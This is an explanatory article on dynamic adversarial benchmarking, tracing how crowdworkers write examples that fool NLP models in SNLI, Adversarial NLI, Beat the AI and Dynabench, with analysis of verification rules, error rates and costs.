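# Dynamic adversarial benchmarking: using disagreement between people and a model to find hard test cases

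## What is dynamic adversarial benchmarking, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Dynamic adversarial benchmarking is a method of testing AI models with examples that a chosen model, called the target model, gets wrong and people get right. People called writers compose and label the examples, and other people, called verifiers, check the labels. After collecting enough examples, researchers retrain the target model or replace it with a stronger one, and a new round begins. The method took its present form between 2017 and 2021, mostly in work on language by Facebook's AI researchers and several universities. It was a response to complaints that models soon scored too high on ordinary tests for the tests to remain useful, and that a high score did not show that a model could do the task.

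### How a static benchmark works

A benchmark is a set of test questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare different models on the same questions. In a static benchmark, the questions don't change once they have been collected, so scores from different years refer to the same test.

Most of the evidence about dynamic benchmarking comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives a context (also called the premise) and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and has to decide whether the context entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the three labels to their workers with the context "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from this context, so its label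 is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

Their corpus, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), is a good example of how people build a static benchmark. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label, making five votes with the writer's own. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label, the answer that counts as correct. About 2 percent of the checked pairs had no majority, and Bowman and colleagues left those out of their experiments. They set aside 10,000 checked pairs for the final test and another 10,000 for development,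 which left 550,152 for training.

A model's score on SNLI is its accuracy, the share of test pairs on which its label matches the gold label. Random guessing gets about a third right. In 2015 a simple classifier based on counts of words and word overlaps reached 78.2 percent. Four years later Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, measured 92.6 percent for RoBERTa, a large language model from Facebook. Individual workers' labels had matched the gold label 89.0 percent of the time, so by this rough comparison the model agreed with the majority label more often than a single worker did.

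Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores lie within statistical noise of each other and close to the highest score yet observed. Larger tests have less noise. If two models each score around 90 percent on 10,000 questions, a gap of less than about 0.8 points could easily be luck, assuming the two scores are independent. On 1,000 questions, the figure is about 2.6 points. Saturation in this sense is different from reaching human level, because two models can both beat the human estimate and still score far enough apart for the benchmark to rank them.

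### Short lives and inflated scores

The early argument for dynamic benchmarks relied on how quickly models reached human-level performance on existing ones. Nie and colleagues counted around 15 years before models came near human performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 7 before they passed people on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They gave no number for GLUE, a 2018 suite of language tasks with a single average score, saying only that it had not lasted as long as hoped. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) says that GLUE "saturated within a year". Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gives slightly different intervals of 18 years for MNIST, 6 for ImageNet and 1 for GLUE, but they also get shorter with each benchmark.

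Models quickly passed the human score on GLUE. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, recorded a rise in the best average score from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on May 24, 2019, when their human annotators, non-experts with brief instructions and 20 examples per task, were still ahead. *SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper that introduced GLUE's harder successor, already reported models clearly above that human estimate. Three benchmarks are weak evidence of a trend, though, and GLUE's timing was unlucky, because BERT, the model that made learning from huge amounts of unlabeled text standard practice in the field, appeared the same year. Still, GLUE shows that models could overtake people on a carefully built test in about the time it takes to build the next one.

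Akhtar and colleagues point out that a valid benchmark has served its purpose if it saturates because models have mastered its task. With SNLI, there was good reason to doubt that they had.

The doubt came from an experiment now known as the hypothesis-only test. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a text classifier on SNLI with every context removed. Without the context, nobody can properly judge whether the pets on the couch contradict it. Yet the classifier, which used only single words and pairs of neighboring words, labeled 67.0 percent of the test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. Nie and colleagues later repeated the test with RoBERTa, which scored between 71.4 and 71.8 percent, depending on the training data.

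The accuracy above one third has to come from habits in the writing. Gururangan and colleagues used the term "annotation artifacts" for accidental patterns in how people wrote a dataset that let a model guess labels without doing the task. Workers who needed a quick contradiction used "nobody", "never" or "nothing", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause, which made it longer. For an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". Both words appear in the example sentence from the instructions, which had probably primed the workers. No single item is wrong, but across the dataset the wording of a hypothesis reveals its label far too often.

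It is harder to say how much of the models' success rested on artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. One of the strongest models at the time scored 86.5 percent overall, 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The overall score was therefore inflated, but 72.7 percent is still more than twice what guessing would score, so the model had presumably learned something about inference too. How much it had learned is uncertain, because the hard items may contain other artifacts that a crude word-based classifier missed.

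Removing artifacts from a finished dataset turned out to be awkward. If every contradiction containing the word "no" is deleted, the word survives mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, which creates a new artifact. Language models also produce artifacts, as hurried human workers do. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) applied the hypothesis-only test to hypotheses written by language models. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on human-written SNLI scored 88 percent on examples by GPT-4, compared with 72 percent on SNLI itself. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues had suggested a different remedy, in which a model flags sentences that rely on an overused trick while the workers are still writing.

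### From "Beat the Machine" to Dynabench

Dynamic adversarial benchmarking takes that remedy further. People search for cases where the model's label differs from their own, and other people check that the human label is right. When the model improves, the search starts again with the new version. If the model relies on an artifact, a writer can use it to fool the model, for instance by writing an entailment containing "nobody". Those examples then go into the next model's training data, and the process repeats until the trick stops working.

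Paying people to find a model's errors predates SNLI. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost considered a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If the classifier is right 95 percent of the time, an inspector who samples pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. The usual shortcut is to inspect the pages on which the classifier is least certain, but this finds only what the three researchers called known unknowns. They wanted to find the unknown unknowns, the cases where the model is confident and wrong.

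So they offered workers up to 50 cents for each web address that the classifier got wrong, as confirmed by trusted judges. At first, workers had to wait for a human verdict to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are easy to find and not very interesting, and some submitted random addresses and claimed that the classifier was wrong. In the final design, workers looked for one kind of error at a time and earned more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

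With that design, 27 percent of the submissions in the hate-speech task exposed an error, compared with 9 percent of pages in a conventional sample spread across the classifier's confidence range. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 25 and 16 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because workers could look at the classifier's answer first and submit only promising pages, whereas an inspector's sample includes every page drawn. More tellingly, in a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been fully confident that an offensive page was benign. The errors also had enough in common for a new model to learn them.

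Language researchers borrowed the adversarial idea from computer security, where firms hire hackers to break into their systems. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, adapted a security contest into "Build It Break It, The Language Edition". Builder teams submitted systems, chiefly for deciding whether a film review was positive or negative. Breaker teams of researchers made small changes to real sentences, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. For example, a breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping the system would take "mad" for a complaint. Each of the six sentiment systems failed on about a quarter of the pairs. The organizers also found some of the breakers' own labels questionable and recommended that later contests have outsiders check them. People trying to fool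 a model have a motive to accept doubtful labels.

*Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced repeated rounds with retraining, in a scheme called Mechanical Turker Descent. Thirty workers at a time taught a virtual dragon to follow written commands in a text adventure game. They competed to train the best dragon rather than to fool one, but the interface told them when the current model already handled an example, and after each of five rounds everyone's examples went into a common pool. Models trained on this data reached 41.8 percent accuracy, against 33.4 percent for models trained on data from ordinary piecework at the same total cost. Most of the advantage over piecework remained without the model's feedback. In a version where workers wrote a fixed number of examples, accuracy was 40.2 percent with feedback and 38.6 percent without it. Competition for a bonus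 seems to have mattered more than the feedback.

None of this work had shown that people could write questions that were hard for a machine but no harder than usual for a person. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) showed this with Quizbowl, a trivia contest in which players interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. Experienced question writers used an interface that displayed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that led to them. One writer, working on a question about Brahms, noticed that the model recognized the phrase "Variations on a Theme" and replaced it with the original German title, after which the model failed to answer correctly. Over two rounds, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. The researchers mixed sixty of these with sixty ordinary championship questions and read them to human players, who answered 89.7 percent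 of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2 percent of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A leading system that had beaten an expert team 475–200 on ordinary questions lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the adversarial ones.

By then the parts were all available: a live target model, a reward for fooling it, independent checks on the label, and rounds with retraining in between. Nie and colleagues combined them on a large scale in Adversarial NLI, which collected three rounds of inference examples against successively stronger models. Dynabench then turned the procedure into a public web platform with four language tasks. Meta AI compared the approach to an oral exam, where memorized facts do not help against unexpected questions, and declared that the process "cannot saturate". Nie and colleagues were more cautious, writing that their benchmark might well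 saturate, but that one could then always collect another round. These statements can both be true. The examples from any single round form a fixed test set like SNLI, which later models can saturate, but the process can continue with new examples as long as people can still find errors at a price somebody will pay.

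## How does one round work, and what exactly is being maximised?

The three rounds of Adversarial NLI are the best-documented example of the method. A round starts with a target model and a stock of contexts. In round 1, the model was BERT-Large, which Nie and colleagues had trained on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset that draws on more kinds of text. The contexts were 2,080 Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters. Nie and colleagues expected passages longer than SNLI's captions to produce harder examples, so some of the benchmark's difficulty may come from the passages rather than from people trying to fool the model.

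### From a context to a test item

The writers were Mechanical Turk workers. Each received a context and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label. The instructions described the labels in plain terms instead of technical ones, asking for a hypothesis that was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the context.

The target model labeled each hypothesis as soon as the writer submitted it, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each of the three labels. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again with the same context, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds. If it chose another label, the writer had apparently fooled it and only had to add a short explanation of why it might have failed. The probabilities helped writers decide what to try next. For example, a writer whose rewording lowered the model's probability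 for the target label from 95 to 60 percent had reason to make more changes of the same kind.

From round 2 on, Nie and colleagues used several versions of the target model, each trained from a different random starting point. The system picked one at random for each turn, so a quirk that only one version had was much less useful to a writer.

Two verifiers then labeled each apparent error. If they split, a third verifier broke the tie. Two verifiers who agreed on a different label could also overrule the writer. Each example ended up in one of these places:

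| Model's label | Verifiers' labels | Where the example goes |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the writer's | None (nobody checks it) | Training set |
| Different from the writer's | The first two match the writer's | Training, development or test set |
| Different from the writer's | One of the first two matches the writer's, and so does the third | Training, development or test set |
| Different from the writer's | Two verifiers agree on another label | Training set |
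| Different from the writer's | No agreement | Discarded |

One context from round 1 is about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, and mentions the places he worked before his assassination. The target label was entailment. The writer submitted "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia", and the model labeled it neutral. The writer explained that an assassination requires another person, and guessed that the model had not recognized the phrase "laid waste". Both verifiers chose entailment, so the example counted as a verified error without a third opinion.

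The sentence is strange because "lay waste to" usually describes what armies do to cities, and hardly anyone would use it about a single victim. But people can still work out what the writer must have meant. The procedure allows odd English as long as readers interpret it in the same way.

One example from round 2 needed the third verifier. The context defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The writer labelled it contradiction, and the model predicted entailment. One verifier chose contradiction, another chose neutral, and the third agreed with the writer. The neutral vote is defensible, since a weapon made for close combat might also be worth throwing, but the recorded label is contradiction alone.

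### What goes into the test set and what goes into training

The development and test sets contain only verified errors. Nie and colleagues also balanced the test set so that each label appears equally often. Round 1 had a single target model, so that model scores zero on the round's test set by construction. This zero doesn't measure how good the model is, because a model that writers fooled once in a thousand tries would also score zero on a test of those failures. The useful measure is how often writers fooled the model while collecting the examples.

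Unlike the development and test sets, the Adversarial NLI training set consists mostly of failed attempts, in which the model gave the label the writer wanted. Over the three rounds, verified errors made up 9.52 percent of the examples, or roughly 16,000. The development and test sets took 6,400 of them, which leaves about 10,000 among the 162,865 training examples, or 6 percent. Only the writer checked the labels on the failed attempts, although the model's agreement is itself a weak check.

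Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers for the test set and kept everything those people wrote out of the training data, to guard against annotation artifacts. If the same people write both sets, a model can learn their habits in training and use them to score higher on the test.

Nie and colleagues called the difference between scores on the reserved writers' examples and on the whole test set negligible, which seems a little generous. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 53.7 percent on the whole test set and 49.7 percent on the reserved writers' part. BERT's score fell from 49.3 to 44.2 percent, and that of XLNet, another language model, fell from 55.1 to 52.0. RoBERTa's score did not drop when it had trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI (31.1 percent on the whole set and 31.4 on the reserved writers' part). The pattern may be partly due to chance, but it is what one would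 expect if the models had picked up some habits of the writers they trained on.

### The objective

The rule for a verified error is easy to write down. Let x be a context together with its hypothesis, y the writer's label and f(x) the target model's label. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the verifiers' labels, where v₃ exists only if the first two verifiers split. The example counts when

f(x) ≠ y, and two of v₁, v₂, v₃ equal y.

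For a given context and label, the writer looks for a hypothesis that maximizes disagreement between people and the model, provided that people agree with each other.

The writers' pay followed the same rule. Nie and colleagues paid a standard rate, plus a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed verification. They raised the payments in later rounds, when the model was harder to fool.

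If a fraction p of all possible verifiers would choose the writer's label, and verifiers decide independently, the first two both match the writer with probability p². They split with probability 2p(1 − p), and the third then has to match the writer, which adds 2p²(1 − p). The total chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. If 95 percent of people would choose the writer's label, the example passes 99 percent of the time. If only 10 percent would, it passes about 3 percent of the time. The procedure is therefore good at stopping plain mistakes but much worse at stopping contested examples. If 60 percent of people would choose the writer's label, the example still passes 65 percent of the time.

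Suppose there were no verifiers and writers were paid a bonus for every case in which f(x) ≠ y. A writer with the Mora García passage and the target label "contradiction" could write "Mora García was a journalist." The model would correctly label this entailment, which differs from the target label, so the writer would collect the bonus on the first try. This trick works whenever the model gets an easy sentence right, so it becomes more reliable as the model improves, while honest attempts earn the bonus less often. A rule that rewards disagreement alone would therefore select for wrong labels, most strongly with the best models.

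With verifiers, the same writer loses the bonus, and the sentence can enter the training set only under the label that the verifiers chose. Some temptation remains, because the job ends as soon as the model's label differs from the target label, so a careless sentence on the first try saves the writer up to nine more attempts. Honest mistakes affect the data in the same way. In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer on about 30 percent of the examples, but the verifiers backed the writer on only 18 percent.

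Agreement among people also doesn't guarantee that a label is true. One context in round 2 describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 horror film, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The writer labelled this entailment because the year was 2019, so by the same reasoning the label would no longer hold in 2020. Two verifiers agreed with the writer, and the model's answer, contradiction, was counted as wrong.

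The objective leaves out several things a tester might want, including the size of the error. The final design of "Beat the Machine" paid more for errors in which the model was confident, but Adversarial NLI did not. A writer who barely gets the model to prefer a wrong label earns as much as one who finds a confident error, and has no reason to continue after the first success. Kiela and colleagues noted that adversarial examples appear to lie closer to a model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one label to another, as they would if writers stopped at the first error.

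The rule also doesn't reward variety. Writers can repeat a trick for as long as it works, and only new contexts and the random choice among model versions limit this. Nor does the rule consider how often a sentence like the example would come up in ordinary use. Kiela and colleagues defended the emphasis on worst cases because they wanted models that could handle them in critical systems. They also accepted that collecting only adversarial examples makes unnatural data more likely, and recommended combining these examples with ones from ordinary sources.

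### How the rule changes with the task

With three labels to choose from, it is obvious when the model and the writer disagree. Disagreement is harder to judge in question answering. In the version that Kiela and colleagues adopted, the writer reads a Wikipedia passage, asks a question about it and marks the answer in the text. The model also picks out a stretch of the passage as its answer. Two people who both understood the question might mark "2004" and "in March 2004", so requiring identical answers would count many correct answers as errors.

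A score called F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the human's. Precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the human answer, and recall is the share of the human answer's words that also appear in the model's. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The model counts as fooled when F1 is 40 percent or less. If the human answer is "2004" and the model's is "in March 2004", precision is one third and recall is 1, so F1 is 50 percent and the model does not count as fooled.

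The F1 threshold can misjudge answers in both directions. Suppose a passage says a festival ran from March 3, 2004 to March 9, 2004, and the question asks when it began. A model that answers "March 9, 2004" is wrong, but its answer shares two of three words with the correct one, so F1 is 67 percent and the writer gets no credit. Conversely, if the correct answer is two words long and the model gives a ten-word phrase containing both, F1 is only 33 percent and the model counts as fooled. Human checkers can catch the second error by seeing that the model found the answer, but they never see the first, because only examples that officially fooled the model are eligible for verification.

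Sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, keeps the simple rule f(x) ≠ y. Kiela and colleagues varied where the writers started. One group wrote sentences from scratch, while the other edited real sentences from product or service reviews until they fooled the model. The second group generally made substantial changes, and its sentences were more linguistically diverse than the first group's. This result is useful for anyone worried about unnatural examples, although a sentence rewritten to mislead a model no longer quite expresses a customer's opinion.

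As an example of what a writer might try, Meta AI gave a restaurant review that praises the tacos as "to die for" and continues, "It stinks I won't be able to go back there anytime soon". The review is positive, but "die" and "stinks" might lead a model to call it negative.

The rule is hardest to apply when the model writes free text, as in summarizing or conversation, because many outputs can be acceptable and there is no single y to compare with f(x). Kiela and colleagues suggested turning such tasks into multiple-choice questions, or asking the writer whether the model's output is good enough. The second option makes the verifiers even more important, because the first person to judge a failure is the writer, who benefits from it.

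### Dynabench

Dynabench, which Facebook launched in September 2020, offered this procedure as a shared service in a web browser. Before that, a team that wanted to collect adversarial examples had to build its own interface, run a model that could answer writers within moments, and organize the checking. Writers on Dynabench saw the model's probabilities and could use a tool that estimated how much each word had contributed to the model's answer. Researchers could connect the platform to Mechanical Turk or open it to volunteers, and a public ranking listed the people who fooled models most often.

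The platform opened with inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. For hate speech detection, the organizers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. For inference, the platform began a fourth round, following the three in Adversarial NLI. This time the writers faced two models with different architectures, so that the examples would depend less on the weaknesses of one design.

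Kiela and colleagues reported verified error rates between 33 and 44 percent for the four tasks, and took them as a sign that language processing was far from solved. The rate for inference, 33.24 percent, appears next to a total of 170,294 examples but probably describes the fourth round alone. All but about a thousand of those examples came from the three earlier rounds, where the rate was 9.52 percent, so the overall rate would have been about 10 percent even if every new example had been a verified error. Kiela and colleagues warned against comparing rates across tasks, since the interfaces and the target models differed.

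The method costs more than ordinary collection. According to Kiela and colleagues, an example cost about $1.00 to write and verify in Adversarial NLI, compared with about $0.50 in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI. They got these figures privately from the people who built the datasets, so they are best read as rough estimates.

The difference should also grow as models improve. If a share p of attempts produces verified errors, one verified error takes 1/p attempts on average. At round 1's rate of 18 percent, that is between five and six attempts, and at 5 percent it would be twenty. Kiela and colleagues expected costs to rise for this reason. They described the extra expense as a bet that each adversarial example is worth more to researchers, and thought it could be a bargain if the datasets also lasted longer as benchmarks.

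At first, Facebook and its partner universities ran all the tasks. A year after the launch, Facebook AI (2021) opened the platform to tasks from any researcher, free of charge, and reported 400,000 raw examples and eight published papers. *Dynatask* (2022) describes how the new system generated the web pages and model hosting from a short configuration file written by the task's owner. Researchers could also upload models to be scored automatically on existing datasets, without writers or verifiers, for speed, memory use and fairness as well as accuracy.

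By September 2022, Dynabench had moved to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware. The platform then had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 contributed examples. MLCommons wanted to use it for a broader range of benchmarks, and much of what followed had little to do with fooling a model. Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* announced a set of 2023 contests called DataPerf, about choosing and evaluating data, with live rankings on Dynabench. The organizers of BabyLM, a contest for language models trained on relatively little text, also took all their submissions through Dynabench. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that they wanted a ranking that stayed open after the contest ended.

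PRISM, a study by University of Oxford researchers and others, also had people interact with models live, but its purpose was to collect their preferences among the models' responses. On Dynabench, 1,500 people from 38 countries talked with 21 language models. MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM* reports 8,011 conversations in total. People's preferences can differ without anybody being wrong, so a procedure that drops examples when people disagree would have discarded much of what the researchers wanted to collect.

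MLCommons later combined Dynabench and DataPerf in one working group. In June 2025, the group's page, *Data-centric ML*, still described dynamic adversarial collection as part of its work and Dynabench as the platform behind it. The group hoped to add three tasks a year, but its objectives also included finding a sustainable way to fund the research. By September 2026, the benchmark menu on the MLCommons home page listed MLPerf and the newer AILuminate, but not Dynabench. The platform may still be running, since a tool for building benchmarks might not belong on that menu.

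## What happened as the rounds went on?

Writers fooled the target model less than half as often in the second round of Adversarial NLI as in the first. In the third round the overall rate barely moved. Nie and colleagues recorded these figures:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large, several versions | RoBERTa-Large, retrained | RoBERTa-Large, retrained |
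| Unverified error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Mean tries per verified error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per verified error | 199.2 | 355.3 | 284.0 | 337.3 |
| Test score of the best RoBERTa model | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | – |
| Test score of RoBERTa without the contexts | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | – |

Round 3 added contexts from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. The verified error rate kept falling on Wikipedia passages but was about 9 percent on the other texts. Nie and colleagues wrote that tries and time per verified error both rose in later rounds. The number of tries did rise, but the mean time fell after round 2, even on Wikipedia passages.

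Verifiers agreed with the writer on 62 percent of the model's apparent errors in round 1, and on about 49 percent in rounds 2 and 3. When the model makes fewer mistakes, writers' mistakes account for a larger share of the disagreements.

Retraining helped with the kinds of cases that writers had found. RoBERTa scored 54.0 percent on the round 1 test set after training on ordinary inference data, and 68.7 percent after training on round 1's examples as well. The larger gains in later rounds, such as the rise from 19.3 to 44.3 percent on round 2's test set, overstate the benefit of retraining, because those test items had all fooled RoBERTa before it was retrained, whereas round 1's had fooled a different model, BERT.

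### Scores without the contexts

Nie and colleagues repeated the hypothesis-only test by training RoBERTa on the same data with every context removed. In round 1, having the contexts was worth 24 points. In round 2 it was worth 2.6 points and in round 3 only 1.6, and on test sets of 1,000 and 1,200 items, gaps of up to about 4 points could easily be luck. A RoBERTa score of 48.9 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model could work out the relation between the two texts in half the cases. It could have scored nearly as well from the wording of the hypotheses alone. (It may still have used the contexts, and got different items right as a result.)

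The difficulty of the test items explains the model's low scores better than poor training data does. To check whether the adversarial data could teach the task, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on those data alone, about 163,000 examples, and tested it on MultiNLI. It scored about 86 percent, the same as BERT after training on 943,000 ordinary examples. The comparison slightly favors the adversarial data, because RoBERTa is the stronger model and reached about 91 percent with the ordinary data. But a model trained on only the hypotheses from the adversarial data scored just 52 to 55 percent on MultiNLI, so the full model must have learned to use contexts.

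The hypothesis-only scores are also well above the 33 percent expected from guessing, so writers' habits still left annotation artifacts in the examples, even when the writers were trying to fool a model. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29 and 33 percent on the three rounds, which means that the new artifacts differ from the ones in those datasets. They are also weaker than SNLI's, where the same kind of model scored about 71 percent.

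### Which inferences fooled the models

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) examined the kinds of reasoning the verified errors required. One linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 examples in the development sets, often giving an example more than one tag.

The most common tag was for reasoning that needs knowledge from outside the text, and it applied to 58 to 64 percent of examples in each round. In one example from round 3, a news report describes a biker who collided with a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." People called this entailment because lampposts don't move, but the model labeled it neutral. Between 26 and 30 percent of the examples relied on what the linguist called tricky language. In one story, a man filling in a survey gives all the information he feels comfortable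 sharing, and the hypothesis says that he gave some of it. The recorded label is contradiction, but the model chose entailment.

The share of examples that relied on numerical reasoning, mostly about dates and ages, fell from 40.8 percent in round 1 to 38.5 in round 2 and 20.3 in round 3. The share that relied on basic devices such as negation, "and" and "or", and comparatives rose from 31.4 to 41.2 and then 50.2 percent. These figures alone don't show that retraining had fixed the models' trouble with numbers and forced writers to try other kinds of examples.

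The change of contexts explains the drop in numerical examples better. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and fiction rarely does. Of the Wikipedia examples, 39.7 percent have a numerical tag, compared with 3.5 percent of the fiction examples. Williams and colleagues warned that genre probably had a large effect, and a rough calculation from their percentages supports this. The development sets contain 2,200 Wikipedia examples, so about 873 of them are numerical. Rounds 1 and 2 account for 793, which leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, or 40 percent, the same share as in round 1. Numerical errors became rarer per attempt, but only at the same rate as errors in general. The early rise in basic inferences more likely reflects a change in the models or the writers, since rounds 1 and 2 both used Wikipedia.

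### Three models of rising strength

The contexts, the rules and the model all changed during Adversarial NLI. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept more of the procedure fixed. They ran the same question-writing task against three models in separate experiments, with no retraining in between. The weakest model, BiDAF, predated BERT, and the others were BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and had F1 scores of 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 percent on ordinary SQuAD questions.

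Workers received $2.00 to write up to five questions about a SQuAD passage, and they revised each question until the model answered it wrongly. For each model, Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions that it answered wrongly. Workers succeeded 59.4 percent of the time against BiDAF, 47.1 percent against BERT and 44.0 percent against RoBERTa.

The models rank in the same order by SQuAD score as by how hard they were to fool, but RoBERTa was much easier to fool than its SQuAD score suggested. Its shortfall from a perfect F1 score was less than a third of BiDAF's, yet the writers' success rate was only a quarter lower against RoBERTa than against BiDAF.

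These success rates include invalid questions. For the development and test sets, Bartolo and colleagues asked at least three other people to answer each question, and kept it if at least one of them matched the writer's answer. About 88 percent of the questions written against BiDAF passed, compared with 85 percent for BERT and 83 percent for RoBERTa. If the same shares apply to all the wins, writers produced a valid winning question roughly 52, 40 and 36 percent of the time against the three models, in that order. The questions that passed also became harder for people. A randomly chosen validator's F1 score on the test questions fell from 78.5 percent for BiDAF's set to 73.7 percent for RoBERTa's.

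People asked different questions when they had a model to beat. In samples of 100 questions, 57 percent of the ordinary SQuAD questions had an answer stated almost word for word in the passage, compared with 8 percent of the questions written against BiDAF. Comparison questions, such as "Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin?", made up 11 percent of the questions written against BiDAF, but only 1 percent of those written against BERT and 3 percent of those written against RoBERTa. The samples are small, but BiDAF also did worst of the three on a separate dataset full of comparison questions, so the writers had probably found a real weakness.

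### What a falling error rate measures

Nie and colleagues considered a lower error rate a sign of a better model if the quality of the writers and the difficulty of the contexts stay constant. The pay, the limit on tries and the strictness of verification also have to stay constant. Several of these changed between rounds 1 and 2.

The limit on tries per context rose from 5 to 10, which can lower the error rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose half the contexts are easy, with a 50 percent chance of success on each try, and half are hard, with a 5 percent chance. With a limit of 5, about 18.5 percent of all tries succeed. With a limit of 10, writers make many more tries on the hard contexts, and the rate drops to 14.0 percent. Writers may get better as they see the model's responses, which would raise the rate. The higher limit also makes the average numbers of tries in rounds 1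 and 2 hard to compare.

The random choice among several versions of the model, also new in round 2, probably made the model harder to fool. Higher pay presumably had the opposite effect by making writers more persistent. Because RoBERTa replaced BERT at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the drop from 18.33 to 8.07 percent came from training on round 1's examples. The much smaller drop from 8.07 to 6.92 percent on Wikipedia is better evidence that retraining helped, because the type of model and the limit on tries stayed the same.

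The fooling rate also depends on the writers. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) found that the rate fell over 20 rounds when they kept updating the model and stayed roughly level when they didn't. Even for the unchanged model, it varied from round to round because different workers took part. Writers can also raise the rate by choosing which passages to write about. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), three language specialists skipped passages when they agreed that even one successful question would be difficult to write.

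Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, ran a fairer comparison. They assigned writers at random to one of four RoBERTa models that differed only in their training data, and didn't tell them which one they had. Everyone earned $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus for each verified error. Nobody could write more than 50 questions. To keep busy writers from dominating the result, the researchers calculated an error rate for each writer and then averaged the rates:

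average error rate = (1/n) × Σ (verified errors by writer i / questions by writer i),

where n is the number of writers. The model trained only on SQuAD had an average rate of 20.7 percent. Adding the human-written questions from *Beat the AI* reduced it to 17.6 percent, and adding about 315,000 machine-generated questions as well reduced it to 8.8. A version with another 1.5 million generated questions came out at 12.3 percent, so either the extra data did harm or the measure is still noisy by a few points.

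A model can evidently learn to answer the last round's questions without becoming much harder for new writers to fool. Adding the human-written training data raised the share of exactly correct answers from 15.8 to 41.7 percent on a fixed set of test questions that people had written against RoBERTa in *Beat the AI*. New writers could still fool the model almost as often as before. The generated questions added only 5 points to that test score but halved the live error rate.

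Error rates from different projects are even harder to compare. Kiela and colleagues listed a rate of 33.24 percent for inference on Dynabench, but this isn't evidence that models had become easier to fool since Adversarial NLI, because the fourth round had new contexts and new target models.

### Paying for rarer errors

By 2021, the growing effort needed to find each error had become a serious problem in question answering. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) targeted the top model in Dynabench's question-answering ranking, and only 1.86 percent of the writers' examples were verified errors. The median time per verified error was 4,863 seconds, or 81 minutes. Stricter checking probably accounts for part of the low rate, as the researchers suggested.

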